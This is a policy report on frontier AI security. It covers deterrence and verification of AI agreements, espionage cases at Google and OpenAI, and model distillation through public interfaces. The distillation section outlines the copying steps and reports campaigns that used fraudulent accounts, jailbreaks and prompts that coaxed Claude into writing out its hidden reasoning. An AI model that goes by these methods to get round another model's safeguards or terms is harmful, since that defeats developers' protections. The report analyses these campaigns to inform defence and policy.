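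Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They propose talks about red lines, gradual escalation and eventually inspections to make miscalculation less likely. They add that the threat could be useful even if it doesn't stop a programme, because it could push a rival towards safer methods or make it spend money on defences. They are probably right about the source of the fear, but an open threat to attack would not necessarily reduce it. Cyber intrusions between great powers are already common, whereas missile strikes on a nuclear-armed rival's civilian industry would be new. The early steps of escalation are therefore much more believable than the later ones, but the later ones are the most likely to halt a determined state.

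Delaney put rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39%, so the total mostly reflects his judgement.

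Other RAND authors seek stability through defence. Mazarr proposes mutual promises not to attack AI projects, backed by better intelligence and by hardened, dispersed and partly hidden data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI infrastructure that could survive an attack. But if China hid and dispersed its data centres in the same way, American intelligence would see less of them.

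### What satellites could verify in nuclear treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union used intelligence for decades to verify arms-control agreements. Two agreements from 1972 allowed each side to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", which in practice meant photographic satellites, radars and listening posts that followed missile tests. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems or obstruct them by deliberate concealment.

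Negotiators chose limits that these methods could verify. They counted missile silos and submarines, which satellites could photograph, rather than the warheads inside the missiles. Limits that required on-site inspection had to wait until the two governments would admit inspectors. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they accepted visits to bases and a permanent inspection post outside a missile plant in each country.

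For AI, the division would run roughly as follows. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer customers.

| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders could check | What would need access or special hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Location, construction, approximate power | Number and type of chips |
| Chip supply | Exports of chipmaking machines, declared sales | Where each chip is now |
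| Size of a training run | An upper limit based on power and time | What the chips actually computed |
| Inference | Services on sale to the public | How many copies run in private, and for what |
| Abilities of a model | Tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models, with proof that they are the real ones |
| Algorithms | Published papers and code | Secret methods, which inspectors might miss too |

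### From counting chips to checking their work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. A site with 5,000 chips would draw about 9 MW, on the same assumptions as the earlier 300 MW example. Seven such sites could together perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs that used more than that amount of computation. Training across sites would probably waste some capacity, but a satellite analyst would still have to identify seven fairly ordinary buildings.

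Chips are easier to track where they are produced. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps of the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes a chip registry and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries that refused the new agency's safeguards would be barred from importing the best chips. This would give importers a strong reason to join, but China would have a weaker one because it makes its own chips.

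Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none are removed. They could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away, but not nearer. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracted it could reply from another machine.

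Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a record of every job and then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The 300 MW site had 165,000 chips, or about 356 million chip-hours over 90 days. At the speed assumed there, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for at least four-fifths of the total to rule one out. If ten such sites could train together, each would have to account for 98% of its chip-hours.

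An inspector could check the records by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting how much data can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Groups that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, which can run to terabytes for a very large model, while sending a written answer takes only a few kilobytes. The limit would therefore allow inference but make large training runs inefficient. It would work less well for newer kinds of training in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results, because much of that work is inference.

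Algorithms are the hardest to control. If a new method halves the computing a model needs, a ceiling of 10^26 operations permits a model that used to take 2 × 10^26. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training across many sites would weaken his scheme. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements, even soon, if they granted enough access, but that most technical methods need years of development. They also make the large assumption that political will is strong.

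### Better security also hides a project

If governments monitor a rival's AI project mainly by spying, good security takes away their main source of information. Delaney concludes that a government that favours MAIM should not seek the highest level of protection against state hackers, because rivals could then neither see enough of its project nor use cyberattacks against it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects could resist hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

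Deliberately weak security is still a poor way to reassure a rival. Criminals and other states could use the same openings, and a rival that can inspect the weights can also steal them. Strong security may also mislead a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja would see hostile intent in a state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, but a developer worried only about theft would adopt many of the same defences.

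Controlled access can allow governments to verify an agreement without exposing developers' secrets. Under the 1972 agreements, each side left its silos visible but kept its warhead designs secret. An AI agreement could similarly forbid the concealment of large data centres while allowing developers to protect their weights and methods. Security can also help verification. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if a model's weights cannot leave a data centre, inspectors can monitor its use by watching that one site. Inspectors would need to check the activities covered by the agreement without learning how to copy the model, and governments would have to trust the equipment that made this possible.

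### The US-China dialogue

The talks between Washington and Beijing are much more modest. On 25 September 2026, as President Xi Jinping ended a visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day but described the subject as AI, not superintelligence. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) include no inspections, exchange of data about chips or limits on training. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the two sides had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

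In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such an exchange comes closest to monitoring, but a government can explain its testing methods without disclosing any results.

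Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

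A Cold War precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents. It limited no weapons and gave neither side a right to inspect. The first arms limits followed eight months later, but the two governments had been negotiating them since 1969. No comparable talks on limiting AI are publicly known. Each government would learn from an incident channel only what the other chose to disclose. If Beijing or Washington described an intrusion as an accident, the other government would still need its own intelligence to judge whether that was true.

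## Who is trying to steal frontier AI, and what has been taken?

The best public evidence of AI theft comes from criminal trials, because prosecutors must show their evidence and the defence can challenge it. A charge alone gives only the prosecution's version. Officials' warnings may rest on good secret information, but outsiders cannot check it, and press reports about spying rely heavily on anonymous sources. The public record up to December 2026 contains a full trial over secrets taken from Google, a pending case about a hidden recorder at OpenAI, and many reports of suspicious approaches to staff. No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights.

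### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains AI models. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reported on his trial, he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China the next year. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. He started moving documents out of Google that month, and in June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer.

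The Google engineer copied text and screenshots from the company's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's monitoring software looked for details such as a document's author and original folder, which the copying removed. By spring 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

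The US Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that more than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A competitor could use them to build a machine for training models. The department did not mention model weights.

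Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed 66 uploaded files, and an investigator questioned Ding by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, so the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge at the office in California. Google could have noticed that his laptop and badge were in different places, but it reopened the case only in late December, when an outsider reported that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. On one slide, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his house the day before he was due to leave.

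In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and left the trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

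Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage because the evidence of his dealings with the Chinese state dated from after he uploaded the files. He uploaded them between May 2022 and April 2023, then met a state-owned company and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in autumn 2023. Prosecutors argued that his copying of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria told them in June that they had not presented the December copying to the jury as a theft, Courthouse News reported. He found that by late 2023 Ding had at most "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

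On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum sentence for each trade-secret count was ten years. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can impose sanctions without a criminal trial, so these sanctions do not fill the gap in the espionage case.

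It is also unclear whether anybody in China gained much. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. He was testifying for one side, but an investment firm that turned Ding and Rongshu down had also complained that their pitch left out many technical points. The case is good evidence that an employee can remove thousands of pages from a company with extensive monitoring, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese intelligence does, since prosecutors did not prove that any official had asked for the files.

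### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room that its executives used. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. They allege that he asked about meeting rooms and calendars and planned to plant more devices. He has pleaded not guilty.

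OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption. Investigators identified it as a XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Hobbyists can buy this board cheaply online and program it themselves, so neither the hardware nor the fact that a Chinese company makes it is evidence that a state was involved.

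When opposing bail, prosecutors made allegations that went beyond the charges. They said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government and had put some recordings on Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also said a member of the Saudi military had paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son a few days after his arrest. A Saudi citizen may well have friends or relatives in state service, so such contacts prove little by themselves.

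In November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, on 24 November, they told the court that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may hold confidential files for his work, and to prove theft prosecutors would also have to show that he meant to use them for somebody else's benefit. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants to postpone it.

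Senior officials had described the case in stronger terms. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, linked it to a serious threat to national security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited it as an example of how far people will go to "supplant our leadership" in AI, but did not call it state-sponsored, Asianet Newsable reported. The charge does not establish whether there was a Saudi intelligence operation.

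### Suspected approaches to staff

A December 2026 *New York Times* investigation drew on court documents and interviews with more than 20 former law enforcement officials, technology workers and security experts. According to the summary in Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, a woman approached a Google AI engineer in a New York gym and said she came from a town near his and shared his interest in climbing. He declined dinner, met her again the next day near his hotel, and reported her. Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy.

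A member of that team said suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to get secrets, had almost doubled in a year, with many aimed at AI staff. The engineer's account is first-hand, but the claim that the woman was a spy depends on Google's judgement. The reported increase means little without the starting number. If Google warned staff more often, they probably reported more encounters they would once have ignored.

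A security training scenario can easily be mistaken for a real case when it is retold. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* article, opens with a spy befriending an OpenAI employee at a playground, then explains in the next paragraph that the scene comes from the company's security training. The same article quotes a security consultant as saying that one arrest means "half a dozen" others are still at work. His firm sells threat assessments, and he gave no basis for the number. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big laboratories. His view draws on inside knowledge of the companies, but it is still an opinion.

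The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies that do classified work, counts foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with a security clearance. It recorded about 2,900 in fiscal year 2025, about 7% more than the year before. This official count does not measure thefts of frontier AI, because it covers every kind of technology, includes failed attempts and leaves out companies without a clearance. It also depends on what contractors notice and report, so more careful reporting could explain the increase of roughly 190 incidents.

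The White House told the *Times* that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025. It was responding to criticism of, among other things, its closure of a technology-theft strike force. Arrests depend on the number of agents working on such cases as well as the number of spies. Estimates of financial losses do not help much either. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* repeats a common estimate that Chinese theft of trade secrets costs the United States up to $600 billion a year. That figure resembles the upper bound of an estimate published by a private American commission in 2017, but the commission's estimate also covered counterfeit goods and pirated software and was not limited to China.

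### Routes into a company

An intelligence service can recruit an employee without mentioning espionage. The clearest proven example is the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, who used a false name and helped arrange for a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid lecture at a Chinese university. He then asked the engineer for increasingly sensitive details about jet engines. The FBI, which was by then directing the engineer's replies, lured Xu to Belgium. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. The same approach would suit the recruitment of AI researchers, who often speak at conferences abroad. Such approaches are hard to judge because commercial recruiting, like the contact Ding had with a recruiter, can look similar from the outside.

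**Investment** gives outsiders a lawful way to get a company's technical information. TechSpot reported that the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned start-ups about international pitch competitions with Chinese backers, because contestants often have to share technical and personal information. Someone who buys a stake in a company can also ask for technical briefings. Most investors want this information to judge the business, so a company cannot treat every request as espionage.

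**Intrusion** means breaking into a developer's computers. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not inform the FBI or the public, so outsiders learned of the break-in more than a year later, through a leak.

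**Suppliers** include the makers of servers, power equipment and software, any of whom could leave an opening in their products. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, warned in April 2025 that the leading data centres were vulnerable to theft of models and to cheap sabotage that could stop them for months. It noted that many important components come mostly from China. *Time*, which saw the report before publication, added that former OpenAI researchers had described two security weaknesses that could have allowed theft, one of which the company had left unfixed for months. OpenAI said the claims appeared outdated. Gladstone visited a data centre and interviewed insiders, but withheld much of the detail for security reasons. Its report provides evidence of weaknesses but does not establish that anyone exploited them.

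### Countries and companies other than China

Clayton named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as competitors with significant technical skills in AI, but public evidence that these countries have stolen frontier AI is thin. A Russian case involving hacking tools shows that there is a market for similar secrets. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, stole eight techniques for exploiting unknown software flaws, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to the Russian government. AI models that find such flaws could attract the same buyer.

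Key4biz's summary of the *Times* investigation also describes a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of the software company Palantir. Investigators believe Russia directed him because of Palantir's support for Ukraine. That would be coercion rather than theft, although an intelligence service could also use threats to obtain secrets.

North Koreans have used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies, mainly to earn money for their government. In June 2025 US prosecutors alleged that people in one such scheme had taken export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The contractor was not a frontier developer, but many software companies hire remotely, and someone hired under a false identity gets the same access as any other employee in that job.

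Rival companies, as well as foreign governments, have a motive to steal frontier AI. Mint reported that OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has made a similar claim. A company that makes such a claim may also want to discourage its staff from leaving.

China's government routinely denies that it steals foreign technology and says its companies' progress is their own work. Russia also denies directing hostile acts abroad. A government would deny an accusation whether or not it was true, so these denials are weak evidence of innocence. The accusers' confidence is not proof of guilt either, since Ding was acquitted on the espionage counts.

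### Weights, methods and plans

The International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public since. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

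Model weights could be stolen without the public learning of it. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence service that learned of a theft from a foreign source would also have reason to keep quiet, to protect the source. Authorised users can also leak weights without any spy's involvement. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers.

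Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but their value falls as better models appear. If a stolen model is eight months ahead of the thief's own, it saves at most about eight months on that generation. Stealing weights also means moving a very large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second and about nine days at a hundredth of that speed.

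**Methods** fit into far smaller files, and a researcher can explain them from memory. A better training technique may help a rival with every later model, but the rival needs skilled people and suitable chips to apply it. Ding's documents fall mostly into this category, and his exchange with Rongshu's chairman shows how unclear the legal line can be. He wrote that Google's documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job.

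**Plans** cover release dates, purchases, negotiations and talks with governments. They go out of date quickly and don't help anyone train a model, but they can be valuable to a competitor, an investor or a foreign ministry. Prosecutors said that Alfozan's phone held images of a confidential document about a strategic partnership. Key4biz reported that one of the recordings on his computer was of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. A government bargaining with OpenAI over a data centre might learn more from such a recording than from source code.

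A rival that wants only part of a model's ability may need none of these, because it can use distillation instead.

### Suspicion based on nationality

AI developers employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Mint reported that several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. The concern has some basis, because China's government can put pressure on citizens abroad through their relatives at home, but nationality is very weak evidence that any one person is a security risk.

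Suppose that 1,000 employees from one country include two spies. A company that suspects all of them wrongly suspects 998 people. If it instead looks for unusual behaviour, using a method that catches half of the spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag one spy and about ten innocent employees. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the Ding case, in which the useful clues were copied files and a badge in the wrong country. A company that suspects only one nationality also overlooks people from other countries, such as Williams, who came from Australia, a member of the Five Eyes, the United States' closest intelligence partnership.

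The US Justice Department has already tried a campaign focused on one country, the "China Initiative", which it began in 2018 to pursue economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned Chinese ties left off grant forms and did not allege theft of secrets. The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job and faced a trial that ended without a verdict before a judge acquitted him in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest, and the department ended the initiative the following month. The department had also counted Xu's conviction among the initiative's results, so the failures are an argument against treating nationality and paperwork as signs of spying, not against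 prosecuting theft.

The damage extended to people who had not been charged. In a survey published in 2023, 72% of about 1,300 Chinese American academics said they did not feel safe as researchers. Those who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower share would matter in a field that depends on immigrants. Public talk about seduction can spread suspicion further. After *The Times* of London reported in October 2025 that Chinese and Russian agents were seducing technology workers, social media users joked about billionaires' Asian wives, and TechSpot reproduced some of the jokes.

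At Ding's trial, prosecutors told the jury that it was no crime to start a company in China or to want China to succeed. Judge Chhabria rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A researcher who leaves for China because American employers distrust her can lawfully take her general skills with her, giving a Chinese developer some of what it might otherwise have needed a spy to get.

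## How is a model copied through its public interface?

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. It requires neither hacking nor an insider, so most of the defences that companies use against spies don't stop it.

### From questions to a second model

Distillation through a public interface takes four steps:

1. The developer opens accounts with the company that runs the teacher, or buys access from a reseller.
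2. It sends large numbers of questions about whatever it wants the student to do better, such as fixing software.
3. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones. For code and mathematics, software can do much of this by running the program or checking the final number.
4. It trains the student to give the teacher's answer to each question.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving a probability to every token that could come next. In the last step, the developer adjusts the student's weights to make this total as small as possible:

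L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gave to that token. The total falls as the student gives higher probabilities to the teacher's tokens. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in 2015, the student learned from all of the teacher's probabilities. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the finished text, so a student trained on that text needs more examples to learn the same thing.

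A copying project can be quite small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, according to a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

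A developer can also use the teacher to mark the student's work or write practice tasks for it. The most valuable material is often the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which many companies hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning may differ from the model's original reasoning, but it can still teach the student a method.

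### What the student learns

Distillation transfers the skills that the questions cover, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities they never thought to test. But distillation lets a competitor keep its own design and train a student that is smaller and cheaper to run than the teacher. The main disadvantage is that the competitor has to keep sending questions, which gives the teacher's owner repeated chances to notice.

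For its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It trained one by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and that copy solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. The other, trained on examples produced with R1, solved 72.6%. Training on a stronger model's outputs can therefore save a developer a lot of work on a small model. But both copies got their basic abilities from Alibaba, which made Qwen, and DeepSeek concluded that further advances might still need stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

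Those basic abilities come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. He said limits on remote computing would have a major impact on pretraining.

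Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. This is plausible, because if a student is trained on the teacher's answers about software, its training data contains few refusals of dangerous requests. But the student's developer can add its own safeguards, so their absence also reflects that developer's choice.

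### Ordinary practice, broken contracts and possible crimes

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers. Some also let outsiders distil their models. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, allows this. No general law forbids the technique.

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A customer who ignores such terms breaks a contract. The company can close the account or sue, but to sue it would first have to identify a customer who used a false name, and it might then have to collect damages in China. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer usually breaks its rules just by using Claude.

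It is less clear when distillation is a crime. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a company has little claim to text its model generated. Trade-secret law might cover hidden reasoning but is unlikely to cover the answers a company sells to the public. The federal trade-secret statute allows reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works) but forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation. A prosecutor would therefore probably rely more on fake accounts and attempts to defeat safeguards than on the training itself. Fake accounts might also support charges of fraud or unauthorised computer access. No American court appears to have decided a case about distilling a frontier model on a large scale.

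Export controls did not settle the matter either. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that the existing controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that American developers face lawsuits over copyrighted material in their training data, and Fortune (2026) raised Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That dispute concerned pirated books rather than false accounts, so the two cases are not equivalent, but the settlement makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that training on other people's work without permission is obviously theft.

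### Anthropic's allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Spread over a month, that would be about 22 a day, which a programmer could easily reach in normal work. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so the real daily rate is unknown. Some accounts were also much busier than average. Anthropic said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and even 1,000 accounts would have had to average 3,400 exchanges each.

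The campaigns were therefore easier to detect by comparing accounts than by examining one alone. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. Resellers made detection harder by mixing distillation with other customers' requests, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Many of those other customers are probably ordinary programmers. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers operating openly on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging app Telegram, some charging a tenth of the official price. So traffic that reaches Claude from China through a reseller is weak evidence of distillation.

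Anthropic said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and had used account data to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The case against DeepSeek depends more on what the prompts contained, because the volume is small. Three hundred engineers each making 22 exchanges a day with Claude for daily work could produce 150,000 in less than a month. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it had an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on chip exports.

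Anthropic's later counts were higher. In June it told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. By September it had found nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns, according to *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Distillation may have grown that quickly, but better detection would also have raised the count.

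### From a White House memo to an advisory

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he described the use of tens of thousands of proxy accounts and of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work out best practices. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing.

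The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments. The cable named the same three companies Anthropic had. In July, American officials complained to Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly issued advisory AA26-251A, which accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The following table comes from the most detailed public summaries, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

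| Company | Teachers named | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Step-by-step reasoning, legal work and use of software tools, for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini | Software engineering and mathematics, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and training data, for M2 |
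| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and multi-step tasks, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The list is specific, but some of the advisory's material resembles what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies confirmed these findings from their own sources, so the advisory should not count as fully independent support for Anthropic's claims.

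DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other teachers on its list came out later in 2025. Answers from those teachers could have improved DeepSeek's later updates, but not the original models. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Of the teachers in SecureWorld's summary, only the GPT-4 models are old enough to have supplied distilled data for V3. DeepSeek had stated in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and not earlier research.

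The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld noted that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state direction. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found government policies encouraging distillation to spread cheap AI through industry, but no instruction to companies to distil American models. Beijing must have known of the allegations by April 2026, when the White House published them, but that does not establish whether it knew of the campaigns earlier or could have stopped them.

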